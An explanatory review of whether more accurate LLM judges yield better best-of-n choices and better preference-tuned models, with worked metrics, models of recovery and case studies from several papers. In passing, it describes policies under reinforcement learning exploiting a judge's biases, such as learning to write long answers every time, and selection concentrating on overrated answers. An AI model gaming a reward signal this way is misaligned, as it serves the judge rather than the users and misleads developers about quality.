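# Whether more accurate LLM judges give better best-of-n choices and better fine-tuned models

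## The question and the terms it needs

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a prompt and two answers and outputs a verdict on which answer is better. Some judges score each answer instead. Developers use these verdicts as a cheaper substitute for human ratings to rank competing models, pick the best of several answers before a user sees any, and train new models. They usually test a judge by counting how often its verdicts match a set of verdicts they already take to be correct.

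Developers usually use a judge to get better answers or a better model, not for the matching verdicts themselves. It is an open question how much an increase in matches improves either.

### A judge with tools

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the match rate on long factual texts, difficult code and maths by giving the judge tools to check the content. Such answers are hard to judge because checking them takes considerable work, and both people and models tend to fall back on how well the answer is written.

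The system first has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each of the two answers, such as whether running code might help to check it, and uses the replies to determine which tools to run. The fact-checking tool splits an answer into single claims, rewords each claim to make sense alone, and searches the web for it. A language model then decides whether the search results support the claim. The code tool gives the answer to OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write its own tests, run them and draw a conclusion. A maths tool uses the same interpreter with a prompt about checking calculations. Finally, a language model receives the prompt, both answers and the tools' results, and gives a verdict with a short reason. If no tool looks useful, the system returns an ordinary judge's verdict instead. If tools look useful for only one of the two answers, the system chooses at random,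 with equal odds, between using the tools and returning the ordinary judge's verdict.

Measuring the match rate requires pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. The code test used 310 competition-level problems from the APPS dataset and paired the dataset's correct solution to each with a GPT-4 program that failed. For the factual test, GPT-4o mini wrote two long answers to each of 100 questions, and between one and three errors were then added by hand to one of the two. The first maths test used 116 problems that GPT-4o had got wrong from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and paired each wrong answer with the right one. A second maths test used 483 problems from another dataset, RewardMATH.

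The ordinary judges in the comparison included a simple prompt that just asks for the better text, and ArenaHard, a popular judge with much longer instructions, which has the model write its own answer before it compares the two. The main results, as agreement with the known labels:

| Test pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
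| Competition code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

The gain on code is very large, partly because the ordinary judges started so low. They all scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These judges tended to prefer the failed GPT-4 programs. Findeis and colleagues cautiously suggest that this may be a known bias of language models towards text that resembles their own.

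On long factual answers the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the comparison. Against the simple prompt the tools add 18 points. Against ArenaHard they add 2, which on 100 pairs means two pairs. Changing nothing but the prompt and the way of reading the verdict out of the reply moved GPT-4o from 63% to 78%, most of the distance that the tools covered. The system fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of these pairs, so its own score hardly depends on which judge stands behind it, and the "gain from tools" is mostly a measure of how weak that judge was. (Human raters without special expertise agreed with about 77% of the labels when they did not call a tie.)

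Elsewhere the tools did less well. On the hard GSM8K problems, ArenaHard beat every version with tools, and overall agreement stayed low, at around 56%. On easy programming tasks, where ordinary GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered scores by up to 9 points, possibly because of noise from the code-running system. On general chat and safety pairs, scores fell by less than 2 points.

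These judges ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the absolute numbers are out of date. The follow-up, a Cambridge doctoral thesis titled *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026), gives the same figures for the same judges.

All the figures in the table measure agreement. Findeis and colleagues mention training as one reason to collect such labels, but they did not use the labels to choose among sampled answers or to train a model, and the thesis adds no such experiment. A team that replaced its 38% judge with the 72% one would probably expect better code, and might well get it. There is much less reason to expect an improvement from paying to move from 78% to 80%.

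### Terms for choosing an answer

The match rate in these results is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of answer pairs on which the judge agrees with the *reference label*. The reference label is the verdict the testers treat as correct, and it can come from people, a program or a known answer. The judge with tools scored 72% on the competition code, which means it picked the working program in roughly 223 of 310 pairs.

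In *best-of-n*, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, the *candidates*, and the system returns the one that the judge ranks first. With n = 4, the user sees one answer and never learns of the other three. Two measures describe how well this goes. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the judge's choice is the truly best candidate. *Recovery* is how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the judge achieves:

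$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}$$

Each quality is an average over many prompts. A judge that does no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, and a perfect judge has 100%.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 candidate. A judge that scores all four the same leaves the choice to chance, so the chosen candidate's quality is about 0.74 on average, which is a recovery of zero.

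As an illustration, the same four numbers show how much pairwise accuracy and recovery can differ. Four candidates make six pairs. A judge that swaps the top two and gets everything else right is correct on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Yet it picks the 0.70 candidate, which is worse than the average random pick, so its recovery is about −27%. A judge that puts the 0.90 candidate first and the other three in reverse order has perfect recovery, though it is correct on only three of the six pairs, the rate expected from guessing. Such cases may well average out over thousands of prompts, but finding out whether they do takes measurement and some mathematics.

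The kind of mistake a judge makes also matters. A *random error* is a wrong verdict unrelated to any feature of the answers, and random errors average out over many labels. A *systematic error* is tied to a feature, such as length or style, and recurs whenever that feature appears. Random errors alone can lower a judge's accuracy to 50% but no further, so the ordinary judges that scored 26% to 42% on competition code must have made systematic ones. Tools can introduce new systematic errors. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes their system made on general pairs and found that it had used the wrong tool in 9 of them. In some of these, the prompt was a dangerous request, and the system fact-checked the replies and chose the more accurate one over the refusal, which was labelled the better reply.

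### Terms for training a model

The *policy* is the model that writes the answers and that training changes. *Preference tuning* means training the policy on preference labels, which is commonly done in one of two ways.

One route goes through a *reward model*, a model that learns from the labels to give any single answer a number. The usual recipe turns the difference between two numbers into a probability. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B has $r_B$, then

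$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would mean the same. A reward model can also do the judge's job in best-of-n, by scoring every candidate and returning the highest.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the policy. The best-known algorithm for this is *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the answer more likely if the score is above the policy's usual score on such a prompt and less likely if it is below. Suppose the usual score is 0.9 and a new answer gets 1.4. PPO raises the probability of each word-piece in that answer,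 but with common settings it stops once the probability is about 20% higher than when the policy wrote the answer. This keeps each update small. Most setups also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from the model it started as, but the policy can still change a lot over many updates.

*DPO* (direct preference optimization), from Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It takes a labelled pair, with $y_w$ as the winner and $y_l$ as the loser for a prompt $x$, and minimises

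$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities above, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the frozen copy. Training should make the policy favour the winner over the loser more than it did at the start. If a pair contains a working program and a failed one, a correct label shifts the policy towards the working program, while a wrong label makes the first step on that pair equally large in the opposite direction.

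Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs labelled before training begins. In PPO, the reward model scores new answers from a policy that changes throughout training, so it soon has to score text unlike any it was trained on.

An experiment that measures the selected answers or the trained policy, and so looks past the labels, is a *downstream test*.

### The argument from agreement to results

People who report a gain in pairwise accuracy seldom explain why it should matter downstream. Their reasoning is presumably that if judge A agrees with the reference labels more often than judge B, A will pick better answers, and a model that learns from A's labels will be better too. That conclusion follows only if five further things are true.

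1. The test pairs resemble the pairs that the judge will meet in use. The competition-code pairs each set a ready-made solution against a GPT-4 failure, whereas in best-of-n all the candidates usually come from one model, so the difference in style that seems to have misled the ordinary judges would mostly be gone.

2. Accuracy averaged over pairs fixes how well the judge chooses the best of n. Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight. Best-of-n cares only about which candidate ends up on top, and about how much worse the winner is when it is the wrong one.

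3. Errors do not grow under stronger selection or training. If a judge overrates long answers, a choice between two candidates gives that error little room, because often neither is unusually long. Among 64 candidates there will probably be one that is. Reinforcement learning goes further, since the policy can learn to write long answers every time. A test on a fixed set of pairs measures the judge before any of this pressure exists.

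4. More correct labels train a better policy. This sounds too obvious to need stating. But training pools thousands of labels, and if the errors are random, much of the damage may cancel out before anyone cleans up the data. The labels that a better judge corrects may also come from close pairs, where the two answers are nearly as good as each other and the policy has little to learn from either verdict. A handful of systematic errors could matter more than a larger number of random ones, because they all push the policy in the same direction.

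5. The downstream score measures what the labels were meant to track. Labels that come from running code track whether a program works. If the developers then score the trained model with a chat judge that rewards polish, its result can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with working programs.

The fifth premise is also weakened by a problem with the reference labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain that evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item, merge them into one "gold" label, and treat high agreement with that label as a sign of a good judge. They point out that the item or the rating criteria are often ambiguous. There may then be no single right verdict, and a judge can agree with the label more often without being better at anything a user would notice. Findeis and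 colleagues mostly avoided this problem by testing mainly on pairs where experts agree. They accept that outside domains where experts agree, it is less clear what the goal for a judge should be.

The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false. For example, a judge tested on the wrong pairs can still choose well. But then we can't infer the downstream gain from the agreement figure, so someone has to measure it.

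For best-of-n that is fairly easy. The experimenter needs a set of prompts with several candidates each and a trustworthy quality score for every candidate. Any number of judges can then rank the same candidates, and no model needs to be trained. Landesberg stays within this setting, using a fixed judge that makes one choice per prompt. He presents the consequences for training as an implication, which he did not measure.

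The effect on training is harder to test. Each judge has to label its own copy of the training data, which gets expensive when every label involves web searches or running code, and each set of labels has to train its own policy. Two policies can also differ for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as the random order of the training data, so one run per judge may not show which labels were better. Unit tests can compare the policies on code, but for open-ended writing or advice the practical choice is often another LLM judge. If that judge shares a bias with the one that made the labels, it will count the bias the policy has picked up as an improvement.

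## When pairwise accuracy fixes the quality of the chosen answer

The second of the five premises, that pairwise accuracy determines how well a judge chooses, is the easiest to analyze theoretically. The four-candidate example showed that this premise can fail, but it is exactly true under some conditions. Those conditions give the strongest case for expecting a more accurate judge to return better answers.

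### Three ways to choose with a judge

The simplest method is to have the judge score each candidate alone and then pick the one with the highest score, which takes n calls. Its weakness is that candidates can tie. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), judge models scored ten candidates per prompt from 1 to 5. They often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten, and the most lenient judges gave all ten the same high score, which leaves the choice to chance.

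The judge can instead compare every pair, with a point for each win, and the system returns the candidate with the most points. This takes n(n−1)/2 calls. Many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Running each pair in both orders helps correct for this but doubles the number of calls. When the two verdicts conflicted, Zhou and colleagues gave each answer half a point. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists alternatives to counting wins, including Elo ratings (known from chess) and fitting the formula that turns reward-model scores into win probabilities.

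In a knockout, the system pairs the candidates at random, drops the loser of each pair and repeats until one is left. Each comparison removes one candidate, so choosing from n candidates takes n−1 comparisons. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) run the judge K times on each pair and keep the majority winner, which takes K(n−1) calls. They also study a league, which uses nK calls to compare each candidate with K random opponents and chooses the one with the best average result.

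| Method | Judge calls | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | n | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n−1)/2 | 6 | 120 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n−1) | 12 | 240 | 4,032 |
| Knockout, one order | n−1 | 3 | 15 | 63 |

### A knockout with the same accuracy on every pair

The knockout gives the simplest link between accuracy and choice. (The figures here and in the next model are illustrations, not measurements.) With 16 candidates, the rounds leave 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so the best candidate has to win four comparisons. Suppose the judge is right with the same probability p on every pair, and its errors in different comparisons are independent. The best candidate then comes through with probability

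$$p \times p \times p \times p = p^4$$

or, for any n that is a power of 2, $p^{\log_2 n}$. At p = 0.7 this is 24%, at 0.8 it is 41% and at 0.9 it is 66%, against 6% for a judge that guesses.

A judge that is right on 70% of pairs therefore misses the best of 16 candidates about three times in four. With 64 candidates, the best one needs six wins and gets them only 12% of the time. The chosen answer isn't necessarily worse with 64 candidates, because the best of 64 is usually better than the best of 16, and so are many of the candidates that beat it.

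Under these assumptions, a developer can also raise accuracy by having the judge vote several times on each pair. If it votes five times and each vote is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the majority is right 84% of the time. Top-1 accuracy then rises from 24% to 49%, using 75 calls instead of 15. Extra votes would not help a judge that was always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, even though an ordinary agreement test would also give that judge 70%.

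### True quality and judge score as normal variables

The knockout model is harsh in one respect, because the judge confuses an excellent answer with a terrible one as often as it confuses two near-equals. A second model makes close pairs harder. Suppose that the candidates' true quality q and the judge's score s both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each from its own average in units of its standard deviation, and call the correlation between them r. If the two are jointly normal, then

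$$q = r s + \sqrt{1-r^2}\, e$$

where e is another normal variable, unrelated to s. It stands for everything about quality that the judge's score misses.

Recovery follows in a few steps. The system picks the candidate with the highest s. Since e played no part in the choice, it averages zero for the chosen candidate, whose average quality is therefore r times the average highest score. Call that average highest value $m_n$. For normal variables it is about 1.03 with 4 candidates and 1.77 with 16. A perfect judge reaches $m_n$ and a random pick reaches 0, so

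$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r\,m_n - 0}{m_n - 0} = r$$

for every n.

Pairwise accuracy takes a little geometry. For two candidates, plot the difference in s on the horizontal axis and the difference in e on the vertical one. The two differences are independent and equally spread out, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The judge prefers the first candidate whenever the point lies in the right half of the plane. The first candidate is truly better whenever the point lies in another half-plane, at an angle to the right half whose cosine is r. The judge errs where the two half-planes disagree, which is in two wedges, each as wide as that angle. Their share of the full circle is arccos(r)/π, and so

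$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Solving this for r gives r = sin(π × (accuracy − ½)). For example, an accuracy of 70% gives r = sin 36°, or about 0.59. In this model, accuracy completely determines recovery, and the second premise is exactly true.

| Pairwise accuracy | Top-1 accuracy, knockout of 16 (first model) | Recovery, any n (second model) |
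|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0% |
| 60% | 13% | 31% |
| 70% | 24% | 59% |
| 80% | 41% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

As pairwise accuracy rises, each step adds less recovery but more top-1 accuracy. Going from 60% to 70% pairwise accuracy adds 28 points of recovery, while going from 80% to 90% adds only 14. This is partly because top-1 accuracy gives no credit for choosing a close second, while recovery gives a lot. It is also because judges make more errors when candidates are close in quality. In the second model, a judge with 70% accuracy overall is right only 52% of the time when two candidates are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and 85% of the time when they are two standard deviations apart. At high pairwise accuracy, most of the remaining errors reduce the quality of the chosen answer only slightly.

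If long factual answers like those from Findeis and colleagues met the model's conditions, replacing the simple prompt (63% accuracy) with the 81% judge would raise recovery from about 40% to 83%. Increasing accuracy from 78% to 80% would raise recovery from 77% to 81%.

More candidates can also make up for a weaker judge. A judge with 70% pairwise accuracy picks an answer 1.04 standard deviations above average from 16 candidates, while a judge with 90% accuracy reaches 0.98 with 4. This comparison depends heavily on r staying the same however many candidates there are, which restates the third premise.

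In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the same model, with the reward model's score equal to true quality plus independent normal noise. They solved it numerically and plotted accuracy against a quantity equal to r². In their version, r² is the share of the gain in reward model score that reflects a real gain in quality, so at 70% accuracy about 35% of the apparent improvement is real. Some of the reward models they trained were far from the predicted curve.

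### What the models leave out

In both models, the judge is equally accurate on every prompt. If it is instead right 90% of the time on half of the prompts and guesses on the other half, its average accuracy is still 70%. But top-1 accuracy in the knockout rises from 24% to 36%, and recovery in the normal model falls from 59% to 48% (if quality varies equally on both halves), so average accuracy alone doesn't determine either figure. Chen and colleagues avoid this by defining accuracy for a single problem rather than for a benchmark.

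The errors also have to be random. A systematic error can let a poor candidate win all four of its comparisons, and multiplying four separate probabilities is then invalid. Good average accuracy doesn't help much either, because selection can concentrate on the answers that a reward model overrates, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Neither model allows for ties. If a judge gives 16 candidates whole-number scores from 1 to 5, at least four must share a score, and if candidates tie for the highest score, the system has to pick among them at random. A pairwise test that forces a verdict on every pair won't detect these ties.

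Finally, the normal model assumes that the quality of answers varies continuously. That seems reasonable for essays, but less so for maths answers, which are usually either right or wrong.

### Right-or-wrong answers

With right-or-wrong answers the system doesn't need the single best candidate, because any right one will do. Let c be the chance that a candidate entering a knockout round is right, and let p be the judge's accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. A pair has two right answers with probability c², and then the winner is right whatever the judge does. It has one of each with probability 2c(1−c), and then the winner is right with probability p. The chance of a right answer after the round is therefore

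$$c^2 + 2p\,c(1-c) = c + (2p-1)(c - c^2)$$

Chen and colleagues derive the same expression as a lower bound for a judge whose accuracy is at least p. The second term is the gain from one round. It is zero when c is 0 or 1, and largest when half of the candidates are right. Four rounds, which means 16 candidates, give the following chances that the final answer is right:

| Chance that one sample is right | 70% judge | 80% judge | 90% judge | Perfect judge |
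|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 28% | 41% | 56% |
| 30% | 68% | 84% | 95% | over 99% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Raising the judge's accuracy from 70% to 90% adds about 25 points on the hard and medium problems but less than a point on the easy one.

Chen and colleagues prove that the final answer becomes almost certain to be right as n grows, provided that the model can solve the problem at all and the judge does better than guessing on every pair of a right and a wrong answer to it. They admit that requiring this of every pair is demanding. Their league instead requires that the model sometimes writes right answers whose average win rate is higher than that of any wrong answer, so it can still work when the judge always gets some pairs wrong.

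No judge can help on a prompt where the candidates are all right or all wrong. How often that happens depends on the model and the problems. Zhou and colleagues report results for ten answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. On the school word problems of GSM8K, a random pick was right 82% of the time and a perfect pick 96%, so all ten answers were wrong on the remaining 4% of problems. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, a random pick was right 22% of the time and a perfect pick 53%, so all ten were wrong on nearly half of the problems. Stronger models more often get all ten answers right, and a judge can't help there either.

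An agreement test doesn't measure how often a set of candidates contains both better and worse answers, because its pairs usually contain one of each by design. For example, the judge with tools scored 72% on competition code, but we can't tell from that score how often a set of candidates would contain both a working program and a failed one. Recovery doesn't measure the possible gain either, because it divides by that gain, so a judge can recover 90% when the possible gain is only one point.

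### What accuracy guarantees without the models

Some of the link survives without equal accuracy or bell curves, but it is much weaker. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume only that the reward model has a known error rate ε on pairs of answers sampled from the model that writes the candidates. They measure the result by win rate, the share of times that the chosen answer beats a fresh sample from that model. Compared with a better policy, best-of-n then falls short by at most roughly

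$$n \times \varepsilon \times \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

plus a term for the chance that n samples are too few to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. The factor n appears because best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely as a single sample would. At worst, the misjudged pairs come up n times as often.

This guarantee is useless for ordinary judges. With 90% accuracy and 16 candidates, n × ε is 1.6, but a win rate can't fall short by more than 1 anyway. Reducing n × ε to 0.16 would take 99% accuracy. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other way of choosing from the same samples and scores can improve on the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor, though typical cases may be far better.

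Pairwise accuracy guarantees nothing about average quality unless answers are simply right or wrong. If one answer in a thousand is disastrous and the judge ranks it top, the judge can still be right on 99.8% of pairs. The loss in average quality depends on how bad that answer is, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. With right-or-wrong answers, every wrong answer is worse than a right one by the same amount, so win rate and average quality amount to the same measure and the bound covers both.

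## Agreement across prompts and ranking within one prompt

Both models in the last section compare candidates for a single prompt. Tests of judges that give scores often pool answers to thousands of prompts and report one correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores. A judge can do well on that measure by recognizing which prompts tend to get good answers, even if it can hardly tell which answer to a given prompt is better. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so knowing which prompts are easy doesn't help the judge choose between them.

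### Prompt mean and residual

Call the judge's score for candidate i on prompt x $s_{xi}$, and the candidate's true quality $q_{xi}$. Each splits into the average over that prompt's candidates and what is left over, the residual:

$$s_{xi} = \bar{s}_x + u_{xi}, \qquad q_{xi} = \bar{q}_x + v_{xi}$$

Suppose a judge gives four answers to a cooking question 95, 90, 90 and 85, and four answers to a tax question 55, 50, 50 and 45. The prompt means are 90 and 50, and the residuals are the same for both questions. Subtracting 90 from every cooking score wouldn't change which answer comes first, so the prompt mean has no effect on selection.

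It can have a very large effect on the correlation. Let $B_s$ be the share of the variance in judge scores that lies between prompt means, and $B_q$ the same share for quality. Then

$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{means}}\sqrt{B_s B_q} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_q)}$$

In Landesberg's main data, these shares are 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores. The two square roots are then about 0.77 and 0.22, so the prompt means get three and a half times the weight of the residuals. A judge that predicted every prompt's average reference score exactly and gave that score to all four candidates would have an overall correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, but its recovery would be zero.

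Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem when both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, because the prompt's mean cancels out. But ties and easy pairs cause other problems, and Landesberg's data show both.

### Best of four on Chatbot Arena prompts

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and used four candidates for each. The judge, which he identifies as GPT-5, scored each candidate separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. It picked the best candidate about 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 23.2%).

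By the formula, ranking within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that captured the differences between prompts equally well but ranked each prompt's candidates at random would still have reached 0.41. Few readers of a validation report would worry about the difference between 0.41 and 0.47, but the judge at 0.41 would be useless for choosing among a prompt's candidates.

In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so it should have been 27%, but it was 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall largely to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. It was right on 67.6% of the pairs it did separate. In the normal model, that accuracy would mean a recovery of 53%. But the system has to choose at random between tied candidates, so each tied pair counts as half correct. Including the ties lowers the accuracy to about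 56% and the predicted recovery to 18%, which is fairly close to the measured 21%. Pairwise accuracy therefore predicts recovery reasonably well here, provided ties are counted.

Landesberg also gives a case where agreement rises but the choices stay the same. For each of five judges, he fitted a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected reference scores without ever reversing their order. This raised the overall correlation by 23% on average. Recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points, because the candidate with the highest score before the conversion still has the highest score after it. A version that also accounted for answer length raised the correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points. It did so by breaking ties, and it made the judges' verdicts on separated pairs 3.7 points less accurate.

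### Five judges on the same prompts

The five judges scored candidates for the same sample of 500 prompts. The fifth column of figures below is calculated from Landesberg's results, with each tie counted as half right.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Right when not tied | Right, ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
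| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

Among pairs it didn't tie, Claude Sonnet 4 was right slightly more often than GPT-5.2, but it tied more than twice as many pairs and its recovery was 22 points lower. Anyone who compared these two judges only on untied pairs would probably choose the wrong one.

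As Landesberg emphasizes, the overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But the overall correlation also ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation differs only in placing GPT-4.1-mini above Claude Sonnet 4, and those two are too close for 500 prompts to separate. A developer choosing among the five by overall correlation, the measure Landesberg warns against, would have chosen correctly. Five judges are too few to rely on for this, but the evidence that overall agreement overstates how well a judge selects is still much stronger than the evidence that it picks the wrong judge.

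### Where the reference scores came from

The reference scores also came from a language model. Landesberg's benchmark appears to be the one that Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which also began with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and had four similar candidates for each, plus a deliberately unhelpful one. Three of the similar candidates came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a changed system prompt, and the fourth from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, and the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. But in the later paper, Landesberg calls the judge GPT-5.

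Some of the later paper's results fit the earlier description better. In a trial on 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% when it scored each answer alone, nearly four times the main result for what is supposed to be the same judge. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with so few prompts. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against reference scores from GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the main results of 0.47 and 0.27, but recovery was only 2%.

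If GPT-5 did produce the reference scores, GPT-5.2's large lead in the table partly reflects its similarity to GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company. GPT-4.1-mini may have benefited a little too. Landesberg's paper is a single-author preprint, and until someone establishes whether GPT-5 produced the scores, the table is weak evidence of how these judges compare.

Landesberg also found a gap between the two correlations on 512 maths problems where each answer was either right or wrong, so the gap doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and the recovery was 30%. The gap was smaller than on Chatbot Arena, probably because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, compared with 81% of the variance in the Chatbot Arena reference scores.

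### Candidates that are easy to tell apart

Adding the unhelpful answer to each set of candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge and its verdicts on the similar answers were unchanged. Among separated pairs, the judge was right on 98.2% of those with an unhelpful answer and 67.6% of the rest, or 88.2% overall. Recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% because a random pick now lands on the unhelpful answer one time in five, so merely avoiding that answer counts as a gain. A high recovery is therefore not very informative unless the candidates resemble those the system will sample in use. The competition-code pairs of Findeis and colleagues have a similar weakness.

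*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder judging becomes when one model writes all the candidates, as is usual in best-of-n. Feng and colleagues collected 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, while Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the whole hard set. Each judge compared every pair of answers within a set in both orders, and the researchers counted the pairs on which its two verdicts conflicted. Conflicts were about three times as common in the hard set. Even the best judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

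A consistent judge can still be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy directly. But if one answer is better, a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places must be wrong at least once. People also found the hard set harder, with twenty graduate-level researchers taking 10.4 minutes per comparison on it and 7.3 minutes on the easy set.

Landesberg ran a small pilot with candidates from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, which gave four new answers to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 gave the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. That recovery is very low, but 24 prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. If results vary between prompts as much as they did in the main benchmark, the estimate is uncertain by around 30 percentage points in either direction.

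### Scores or comparisons

One way to recover the information lost in ties is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. When Landesberg did this with pairs of similar answers, best-of-2 recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge evidently picked up on differences that its scores had not reflected.

This gain did not appear in best-of-4. An early estimate put the recovery from comparisons at 51.3%, but only 0.02% of the prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. Landesberg then collected all six for smaller samples. With GPT-4.1-mini and 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from scoring each answer and 12.3% from comparing all pairs. The comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens (the word-pieces that developers pay for). With GPT-5 and 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% from scoring and 68.6% from comparing. These samples are too small to show that comparison is worse, but a 40-point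 gain for GPT-4.1-mini would probably have shown up.

One possible reason is that comparison strengthens some biases. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on two sets of human-labelled answer pairs. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers from various models. The adversarial part of LLMBar contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it.

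| Judge | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, comparison | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparing answers side by side helped every judge on ordinary pairs but hurt them all on the deceptive ones. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers together draws the model's attention to superficial differences. They read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaws of the worse answer. Their remedy is to have the judge write a separate assessment of each answer before comparing the two, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 49% to 71%.

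Ties may account for part of the contrast in the table. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the judge's whole-number scores, which often tie. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, which almost never produces ties. The scoring format therefore had an advantage on LLMBar's deceptive pairs that it didn't have on MT-Bench's ordinary ones. The harm from comparison was also much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and today's models are stronger than either. Landesberg's trial with GPT-5 is more recent, but it used only 40 prompts and didn't look for these biases.

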